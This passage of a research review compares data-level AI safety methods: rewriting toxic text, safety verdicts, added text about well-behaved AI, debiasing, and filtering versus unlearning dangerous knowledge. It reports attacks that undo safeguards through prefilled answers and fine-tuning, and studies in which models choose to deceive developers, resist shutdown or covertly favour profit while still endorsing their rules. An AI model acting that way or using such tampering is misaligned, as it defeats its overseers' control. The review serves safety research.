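A version with a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.85, while a more faithful version with a toxicity of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.80.

After fine-tuning on the rewritten statements, GPT2-XL wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 18% of prompts, down from 54%. For three models with about 7 billion parameters, the rate fell from 59–79% to 13–16%. When Shao and colleagues asked for a harmless rewrite without guidance from the smaller model, GPT2-XL's rate fell only to 48%.

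The models fine-tuned on rewritten text produced more repetitive output. In GPT2-XL's output, the number of distinct word pairs relative to length fell by about half. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity also rose, from 7.5 to 18.4. Shao and colleagues used the same toxicity classifier to help choose the rewrites and to score the models. They present the method as a way to clean pretraining data, but they tested it only by fine-tuning models that had already learned from toxic text in pretraining.

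#### Learning to recover from an unsafe opening

If a developer rewrites whole documents, the model never practises responding to unsafe text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by keeping the beginning of each passage and rewriting only the next 128 tokens, so the model learns to continue an unsafe opening safely.

The Meta team combined this with reinforcement learning during pretraining. A judge model compared the rewrite with either the original continuation or an attempt by the model being trained, which then learned from the preferred version. The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained from scratch on particularly unsafe web text. Quality is the share of ordinary prompts for which a judge preferred the model's text to text from an existing Llama model of the same size.

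| Training target | Safety score (0 to 100) | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original continuation | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Rewritten continuation | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Better of original and rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3% |
| Better of rewrite and model's own attempt | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Almost all of the safety gain came from rewriting, and the judge mostly improved the writing. But when Tan and colleagues continued training the existing Llama model, reinforcement learning improved safety more than rewriting did. Training on rewrites raised the model's safety score from 76.9 to about 85, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.1 without any rewrites. In reinforcement learning, the judge chose among the original text and 16 of the model's own attempts.

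A likely reason is that an untrained model produces nothing worth rewarding, so it needs good examples first. This fits with the judge picking the model's own attempts more often as training went on. However, the models trained from scratch made only one attempt per passage, so the two experiments also differ in how many options the judge had.

### Rewriting can leave dangerous facts in place

If a rewrite keeps all the information in a text, it keeps the dangerous information too. In *Beyond Safe Data*, researchers at Tsinghua University demonstrated this problem in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Their 135-million-parameter models were meant to answer questions about what a drug does, including its side effects, but refuse to say which drug would cause a given harm, such as heart failure.

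The team deleted or rewrote every training text that named a harm and then the drug that causes it. Afterwards, they attacked the finished models by supplying the first word of the answer and by fine-tuning them on harmless data.

| Pretraining data | Attacks that worked with a supplied opening | Attacks that worked after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harm-to-drug texts deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
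| Harm-to-drug texts rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Harm-to-drug texts deleted, safety verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deletion failed because the models could reverse facts they had learned from harmless texts. A model that has learned that a drug causes heart failure can name that drug when asked for one that does. The rewritten texts stated the connection outright and added only that it was dangerous. Deleting every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all attacks but lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.

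The last row shows the researchers' own method, which inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each stretch of text. The training text ends after an "unsafe" verdict, so the model learns to check its own writing and stop. The facts remain in the model, but it learns from its data to suppress them.

The method also worked on real web text, with 1.7-billion-parameter models. The attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers through a company's service. The company mixed 30 safety examples into the attacker's data and started each answer with the marker that introduces a verdict. The model with verdicts complied with 7% of harmful requests. Maini and colleagues' model complied with more than 75%, or more than 60% with SafeBeam. The two models had different pretraining data, so the verdicts may not explain the whole gap.

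That protection depends on the company controlling both training and use. Without the extra examples and the marker, compliance rose to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning and to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning. The method therefore offers little protection once an attacker has the weights.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also leave harmful text in the training data and add good examples to outweigh it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving developers or resisting shutdown. A model might learn this behaviour from the many stories and articles about AI systems that misbehave in these ways.

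The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's set and badly in the other's. The researchers then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as building a successor that serves its developers' goals or one that secretly serves the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

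| Pretraining data | Situations that the added texts covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. A model trained with both did about as well as the one with only the added examples, so filtering brought little extra benefit. The model with added examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unchanged data, when both had the same fine-tuning and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

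Fine-tuning also left the model trained on text about misbehaving AI *less* misaligned than the one trained on unchanged data. The researchers suggest that the first model may have become easier to correct, as in the toxic-text experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

Unlike filtering, adding good examples does not require a new model. When they were added only in the last 1% of training, the misalignment rate after fine-tuning was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. The late addition used about a tenth as much synthetic text. It also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability less, from 49% with unchanged data to 47%, compared with 45% when the examples were present throughout.

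A choice between two written options is a weak test of how a model would act, and the team had the resources for only one training run per version. They also found that the added texts did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

#### What happens when fine-tuning contradicts the added text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a late addition of this kind on models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of fair rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained the largest model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

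When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The documents were also poor at teaching rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. For two such rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The documents included examples of models following these rules, and the gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced those examples with general descriptions.

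These results fit the lasting effects in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the fine-tuning data was mostly about other risks, such as toxic language and dangerous requests, and did not reward misaligned choices. Added text seems to help most when later training teaches the same behaviour or at least does not contradict it. Contradictory examples can easily make up 2% of real fine-tuning data, as the unsafe pairs in the Dolci preference data suggest. The problem would also be hard to notice, because the model that had switched to profit still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

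## For social bias, does rebalancing the data or a debiasing algorithm work better?

The best debiasing algorithms have beaten rebalancing in direct comparisons on language models and on classifiers that make predictions from census records. The language model tests put rebalancing at a disadvantage, though, because researchers rebalanced only some extra training text and left the original corpus unchanged. The best-known success of rebalancing comes from an image generator, where it corrected a bias that a data filter had introduced.

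### What counts as social bias

Social bias is a measurable difference in how a model treats or portrays groups of people. A model treats groups differently if it recommends interviews for men more often than for equally qualified women, and an image generator portrays them differently if it draws nearly every chief executive as a man. A toxicity filter would miss both problems because neither requires rude output. Toxicity can also occur without this kind of bias, as when a model insults all groups equally.

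Developers want as little toxicity as possible, but they want no difference between groups, so a remedy for bias can overshoot. StereoSet, a widely used test, gives a model a stereotype score, which is the share of sentences for which it prefers a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50%, and a score of 35% indicates a bias in the opposite direction. A model that chose at random would also score 50%, so a better score may just mean that the model has got worse at language.

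### How the remedies work

Pessach and Shmueli (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, sort remedies by whether they act before, during or after training.

A developer can rebalance the data before training. Counterfactual data augmentation copies sentences and swaps the words that mark a group. For example, it adds "the surgeon washed her hands" to data that contains "the surgeon washed his hands", so that men and women appear equally often in the same context. Reweighting leaves the examples unchanged but gives the under-represented ones more weight in training.

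A developer can penalise the model during training for making more mistakes about one group than another. After training, the developer can set a different cut-off for each group or edit the model's representations.

The classic edit is projection. Older language systems gave each word a fixed vector, called an embedding. Subtract the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", scale the result to length 1, and call it *g*. Projection replaces each word's vector *w* with

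*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *g*) *g*.

The number *w* · *g* is positive if the word leans towards "he" and negative if it leans towards "she". If *g* is (0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is at (−2, 1), then *w* · *g* is −1.6 + 0.6 = −1. Projection therefore adds *g* to the word, moving it to (−1.2, 1.6), where it no longer leans either way. These vectors, like the others in this table, are invented.

| Word | Original vector | Lean (*w* · *g*) | After projection |
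|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−2, 1) | −1 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| receptionist | (−2.3, 1.4) | −1 | (−1.5, 2) |
| captain | (1.4, −0.2) | +1 | (0.6, −0.8) |

### Five remedies on older language models

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared one data remedy with four algorithms on GPT-2 and three models that fill gaps in sentences. For counterfactual augmentation, they trained each finished model further on Wikipedia sentences with swapped words. The algorithms were:

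- **Dropout**, which gives the model further training on Wikipedia while switching off more of its internal connections at random.
- **Iterative nullspace projection**, which trains a linear classifier to detect, say, gender in the model's representations, projects out whatever the classifier used, and repeats.
- **SentenceDebias**, which projects out the directions that separate pairs of sentences differing only in a group word.
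- **Self-debiasing**, Schick and colleagues' decoding rule.

The table shows GPT-2's stereotype scores on StereoSet. Perplexity is for the versions treated for gender bias.

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 62.7% | 58.9% | 63.3% | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 64.0% | 57.3% | 63.6% | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 63.4% | 57.5% | 64.2% | 37.4 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 60.2% | 59.0% | 64.0% | 42.5 |
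| SentenceDebias | 56.1% | 56.4% | 59.6% | 65.5 |
| Self-debiasing | 60.8% | 57.3% | 60.5% | 31.9 |

SentenceDebias has the lowest scores, but it more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, so some of the improvement may come from damage to the model. Self-debiasing reduced fluency far less. It was also the only method that lowered all six scores when Meade and colleagues repeated the tests on BERT. Counterfactual augmentation lowered four of the six, by 1.6 points at most.

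Even those small changes may have little to do with the swapped words. GPT-2's scores after augmentation are within a point of its scores after dropout on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both methods involved further training on Wikipedia, which may explain most of the effect.

The tests also give conflicting results. When Meade and colleagues swapped religious words, GPT-2's score for religion got slightly worse on StereoSet but fell from 62.9% to 51.4% on CrowS-Pairs, close to the ideal 50%. SentenceDebias overshot on the same pairs, scoring 35.2%. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 examples about religion, so a few sentences can change the score a lot.

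This comparison is therefore good evidence for self-debiasing but weak evidence against rebalancing. Swapping words throughout the corpus before pretraining might have a larger effect. Swapping is harder in languages such as French, where gender affects the form of many other words in the sentence.

### Thresholds on census data

Bias is easier to measure in a classifier that makes yes-or-no predictions, because researchers can count its mistakes about each group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 such classifiers. Most predicted facts such as a person's income or employment from American census surveys covering up to 2.3 million people.

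The fairness standard was equalised odds, under which a model must say yes equally often to members of different groups who have the same true answer. The violation is the largest value of

| P(yes | group *a*, true answer *y*) − P(yes | group *b*, true answer *y*) |

over all pairs of groups and both true answers. Suppose a model says yes to 80% of one group's members whose true answer is yes, and to 70% of another's. For people whose true answer is no, the figures are 12% and 8%. The gaps are 10 and 4 points, so the violation is 0.10.

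The simplest remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each group on a finished model's scores. Lowering the second group's cut-off would close the 10-point gap but produce more false positives, so an algorithm searches for the most accurate cut-offs that keep the gap within a permitted limit.

Cruz and Hardt compared this with two methods that alter the data and three that constrain training. They suspected that earlier studies had favoured complicated methods by pairing them with better underlying models. To correct for this, they used "unprocessing", their term for resetting each finished model's cut-offs for accuracy alone. This shows how good the model's scores are without the fairness requirement.

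They then took the most accurate model on each dataset and adjusted its cut-offs for fairness. At every permitted level of fairness violation, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others. The methods that altered the data had the worst trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. One method that constrained training did better, but it took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

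A theoretical reason for this result is that when a model's scores are already close to the best possible predictions, choosing cut-offs for them is close to the best possible way to equalise the errors. Altering the data can still help by improving the scores. On two of the five census tasks, the most accurate model came from a data method, but its lead could be due to chance because there were 1,000 candidates per task.

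The remedy has limited uses. A developer needs to know each person's group to apply the right cut-off, and the cut-off can only be applied to a score, which a chatbot writing a story doesn't produce. Cruz and Hardt did not test the remedy on text or images, where a model's predictions may be further from the best possible.

### Does projection remove bias or hide it?

In the invented example, projection removes the lean of all three words. But "nurse" is still 0.5 units from "receptionist" and 3 units from "captain". Anyone who knows that receptionists are stereotypically women can therefore guess which way "nurse" used to lean.

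Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in real embeddings. They examined one set that other researchers had debiased by projection and another whose training had pushed gender into a single coordinate that users could discard. From each set, they took the words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender before debiasing, and used a program to sort 1,000 of them into two clusters without gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others.

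| How often the original gender lean was recovered | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Projection: clustering | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Projection: classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| Separate coordinate: clustering | 100% | 85.6% |
| Separate coordinate: classifier | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that these methods mostly hide bias. They worried that a CV-screening program could learn to prefer men from stereotypical words in the CVs, even if none of those words is closer to "he" than to "she".

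#### Erasing more than one direction

Later researchers tried to remove gender more thoroughly. *LEACE* (2023) proved that no linear classifier can detect a concept if, and only if, every group has the same average representation. The paper also derived the smallest edit that achieves this:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − W⁺ P W (*x* − average of *x*).

Here W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the data already varies equally in every direction and its average is zero, this becomes ordinary projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model to erase a concept is the same operation under those conditions.

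*LEACE* tested the edit on a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier to the edited representations brought the gap back up to 0.158.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that may explain the rebound. If a concept is statistically linked to the task, as gender is to profession, erasing it across the whole population either removes all linear information about the task from the representations or leaves a linear classifier able to detect the concept among people with the same true answer. In the second case, a classifier could still tell male nurses from female nurses, even if it could not tell men from women overall.

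They confirmed this on four image models, using 85 pairs of celebrity face attributes. They also proposed equalising the averages separately for each true answer. On chest X-rays, this restored most of the diagnostic accuracy lost through ordinary erasure. The method does not hide what can be inferred from the diagnosis itself, such as that a patient with a collapsed lung probably has a chest tube. For social bias, a developer would have to decide whether guessing someone's gender from their profession is part of the problem.

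A guarantee against linear classifiers also doesn't fully address Gonen and Goldberg's result, because their classifier was nonlinear. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports almost completely erasing gender from a common set of word embeddings, and gender became harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that several earlier nonlinear methods still leaked gender. Their own method hid gender better, and it removed less of the useful information from more capable language models, which separate concepts more cleanly.

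Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained one network to compress a representation and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus a gender label. The training penalises any statistical dependence between the compressed version and gender. Because the second network receives the label separately, the first can drop gender but must keep the rest for the rebuilding to work. If the rebuilding is perfect and the dependence is zero, the method provably removes gender and nothing else. But real training only approximates those conditions, and the proof also assumes that everything else in the text is independent of gender, which is rarely true of biographies.

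The objection was correct about the early methods, and newer ones have partly addressed it. They hide gender much better, but the refitted profession classifier shows that hiding gender does not ensure equal treatment.

### How a filter made DALL·E 2 show fewer women

Filtering out harmful material can also create bias. Just as toxicity filters can remove harmless text by or about minorities, an image filter can remove pictures of one group more often than pictures of another. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how this happened in 2022 with the company's image generator.

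To keep violent and sexual images out of the training data, OpenAI trained classifiers on a few hundred labelled images per category, then repeatedly had people label more of the difficult cases. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all the bad images, accepting many false alarms, reasoning that it is easier to train a model on something later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of several hundred million images, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content rules.

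To check the effect of the filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, while the filtered version produced images of almost only men.

Filtering appeared to be the cause, because it had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training images' captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

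#### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI illustrated its remedy with a dataset split evenly between photos of cats and photos of dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cat photos and 75% of the dog photos, two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Counting each dog photo twice in training restores the balance.

Real images don't come with such neat categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each image then received the weight

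weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise broad kinds of image that the filter had made rarer. A more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead.

OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights. On the prompts where OpenAI had noticed the problem, the fine-tuned model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Weighting brought the frequencies of "woman" and "man" in the captions to within about 1% of their original values.

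This shows that rebalancing can repair damage from a filter without bringing back the explicit images. But OpenAI aimed only to match the unfiltered data, which already favoured men as chief executives. The caption counts also describe only the training data, and OpenAI did not publish a count of men and women in the model's images.

The finished DALL·E 2 was still biased. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a further mitigation after early users had flagged biased images. *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data* reports that in March 2023, researchers at Leipzig University and Hugging Face found that DALL·E 2 still showed a higher proportion of men than there is in the American workforce. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that loosening the filters for the next version reduced the bias against generating women. DALL·E 3 also had other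 safeguards, such as ChatGPT refusing to write prompts for some images.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare reweighting with a debiasing algorithm on a current image generator, so it is unclear which would work better there.

### Do the older rankings hold for current language models?

Newer comparisons support Meade and colleagues' finding that a model's own ability to recognise bias is more useful than a little training on rebalanced examples. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on seven language models. One test describes two people, gives no relevant evidence about them, and asks a question such as which one is productive. The table shows the share of answers that avoid the stereotype, averaged over the six models with downloadable weights.

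| Method | Answers that avoid the stereotype |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on counter-stereotypes | 51% |
| DPO, favouring counter-stereotypes | 58% |
| Subtracting a "bias vector" from the weights | 71% |
| Prompt: a warning about bias | 64% |
| Prompt: review and revise the first answer | 79% |
| Prompt: rewrite the question first | 84% |
| Prompt: reason step by step | 85% |

Fine-tuning on counter-stereotypes is the closest of these methods to rebalancing the data, and it did worst. The two methods below it in the table used the same source of examples. One of them, the bias vector, is the change in the weights when a copy of the model learns to give biased answers. With roughly the same examples, the choice of algorithm made a difference of up to 20 points.

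A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50%, and the untreated models scored not far above that. The most successful prompts may work mainly by getting a model to answer that it cannot tell, which is correct in this test but not always. In a second test, with longer conversations, fine-tuning on counter-stereotypes did help slightly, raising the average from 72% to 75%, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 96%.

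In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) wrote procedures for reducing bias based on psychological research into prejudice, such as imagining someone who defies the stereotype. They fine-tuned models on 500 examples of these procedures, prompted models to revise their answers using them, or did both. On five bias tests, training alone brought modest gains. Training and revision together ranked first for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, ahead of eleven existing methods. For two larger models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, revision alone ranked first.

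By this measure, the two methods complement each other in the small model, but training adds nothing to revision in the larger ones, perhaps because larger models can already carry out the procedures. The measure is an average rank, so it shows little about the size of the difference.

#### When prompts fail

Prompts may do worse in real use than in these tests. *DeFrame* (2026) points out that prompting methods often don't account for how much a model's answers depend on the wording of the question. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found a similar weakness when models screened job applicants. With simple instructions and a warning against discrimination, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%,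 interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups despite the warning. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and did not reveal the bias.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. They found the directions that separate race and gender in a set of artificial examples, and changed each activation *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*,

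where *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If the averages are 1 and 3, every activation moves to 2 along that direction. Ordinary projection would move it to 0, a value that neither group normally has, and this badly damaged some models.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership in a college's alumni network. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. So projection has become more useful than Meade and colleagues' results suggested, at least for yes-or-no decisions by models whose activations a developer can edit.

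Whenever Karvonen and Marks found a bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. This suggests that fine-tuning those models on counter-stereotypes could widen the gap, though the study did not test a data remedy.

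## How well does filtering keep dangerous knowledge out, compared with unlearning it?

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more durable than unlearning it. In one study that used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, undoing the best filter took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing a well-known unlearning method. But a filter can still be cheap to undo. In an October 2026 study of protein models, about $80 of computing restored the performance that a filter had removed.

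### Why missing knowledge is safer than suppressed knowledge

Most safeguards, such as refusal training and output filters, try to stop a model from using knowledge it already has. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this approach can only plausibly work when people reach the model through an interface its developer monitors.

If filtering keeps a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, there is nothing to suppress later. The model can still produce an abusive tone, which needs only the ordinary words that filtering leaves in place. It may also work out missing facts from related ones or, as O'Brien and colleagues found, use facts supplied in the prompt.

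### How RMU unlearns

A developer who has already trained a model can try to remove the knowledge instead. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced both the WMDP test and an unlearning method called RMU ("representation misdirection for unlearning"). For companies that run their own models, they thought filtering was inadequate because fine-tuning can put the missing knowledge back, whereas a company can unlearn after any fine-tuning, just before it serves the model.

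RMU needs a collection of dangerous text and a collection of harmless text. It works as follows:

1. A program picks a random direction *u*, of length 1, and keeps it fixed.
2. On dangerous text, training pushes the activations *a*′ at one layer towards the point *cu*, where *c* is a large number.
3. On harmless text, training holds the activations close to their original values *a*.

The quantity to minimise is

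loss = ‖*a*′ − *cu*‖² (on dangerous text) + α ‖*a*′ − *a*‖² (on harmless text),

where α sets how strongly to protect everything else. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* sums up the aim as scrambling the activations on hazardous data and leaving them unchanged on the rest.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) shows that the first term, averaged over many tokens, equals the squared distance from the mean activation to the target plus the average squared distance of the activations from their own mean. For example, if two tokens have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1) and the target is (0, 10), their squared distances to the target are 50 and 90, which average 70. The mean activation, (2, 2), is at a squared distance of 68 from the target, and the spread around the mean adds the other 2. The term reaches zero only if both activations equal the target, so RMU also erases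 the differences between them.

Shkabrii and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that is meant to forget that someone's father was a florist and their mother was a game developer. If RMU succeeds completely, the later layers receive the same activations for both parents, so the model must give the same answer for both or give no answer.

Their own method, PINT, only makes the activations statistically independent of the next word. The model can then give the parents two different wrong jobs, such as actor and literature professor. Across eight tests, including dangerous biology and cybersecurity, PINT had the best trade-off on average between forgetting and general ability, though that doesn't by itself make the unlearning hard to reverse.

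#### What the test measures

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing a guide to building weapons, they asked about knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge or a step towards it. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably can't help an attacker much, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

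RMU lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved general ability. Neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the knowledge. Those tests are less relevant to a model with public weights, because an attacker can train it further.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a filter that removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus.

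They first had to choose a classifier. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. For the harmless documents, it answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, a version that doesn't refuse requests answered WMDP questions. They scored most of the candidates on

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules did best, scoring 0.96, but running it over the whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

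The team then trained models on data from three versions of the filter. The small classifier worked well alone, and adding a list of dangerous names brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter useless, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A high F1 on synthetic text is therefore a poor predictor of how well a filter will work.

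To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. Any difference between the models should therefore come from which documents they were trained on.

At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Random guessing scores 25%, so the filter cut the model's lead over guessing by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. If the model guessed at random on every question it couldn't answer, the filter reduced the share it could answer from 11.6% to 7.7%.

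The filter did not significantly reduce performance in general knowledge, ordinary science, prose or code. The maths results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

The effect is real but modest. Two thirds of the measured knowledge remained after filtering, and the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. A stricter threshold would remove more, but Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed chemistry and biology. They also left open whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

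### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested more precise filters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to learn much about weapons, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead while keeping biology. This is a demanding test because medicine and biology overlap so much.

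Filtering whole documents is imprecise. About 77% of the documents in the corpus of educational web pages contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. The filter therefore discarded as much harmless text as medical text, and it missed medical passages scattered through the remaining documents.

They tried two ways of filtering single tokens:

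- **Loss masking** lets the model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them.
- **Token removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

#### How they labelled the tokens

Labels for single tokens are hard to come by. Rathi and Radford made them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. The process had four steps:

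1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After they dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 remained.
2. They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly (four standard deviations above average).
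3. They also labelled any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. This can capture a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".
4. They trained a much cheaper classifier on a sample of 8.2 million labelled tokens, then ran it over the full corpus.

The final classifier uses the text before and after each word, since only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a general-purpose language model.

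When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. A large enough model can still learn other subjects from what remains, though it does somewhat worse at everything.

#### What the models lost

Using 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford tested two kinds of filter at settings that removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. Whenever the two filters worsened prediction of medical text equally, the token filter worsened prediction of biology text less.

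They expressed the size of the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. With token removal, the equivalent was less than 1/7,000 of the compute. This second figure is uncertain because the training runs spanned only about two orders of magnitude in compute, and it seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any in the study. The large gap between the two kinds of filter is more reliable.

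Both filters became more effective as the models grew, because greater size improved medical knowledge more in unfiltered models than in filtered ones. Delaying the filter until 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

Predicting text is only a proxy for medical ability, so the team also fine-tuned the largest models to answer questions. All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and the token-filtered ones did slightly worse in biology. Token filtering made correct free-form answers to common health questions 10 to 20 times rarer, while document filtering had a smaller effect. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria".

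### Undoing a filter and undoing RMU

To test tamper resistance, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied RMU to unfiltered models, with medical papers as the text to forget and old books as the text to preserve. The table shows the results for models with 1.8 billion parameters.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning text needed to undo it (RMU = 1) |
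|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

RMU looked strongest before the fine-tuning attack, when its prediction error on medical text was about three times that of the model with token removal. Its error fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models' error fell gradually.

This pattern suggests that RMU had left much of the knowledge in place. RMU changed only three middle layers of each model, so fine-tuning mainly had to stop those layers from scrambling the activations, whereas a filtered model has to learn medicine for the first time. A developer who compared the two safeguards only by their scores before an attack would therefore choose the weaker one.

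Most of filtering's lead here depends on removing tokens rather than whole documents. Document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much text as RMU, and a different unlearning method might close that gap. But O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering beat other safeguards by about ten times in a larger model, so the advantage varies between experiments.

Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, whichever safeguard they had. This amount fell most steeply for RMU, so filtering's lead grew with model size. It is unknown whether this trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

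### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

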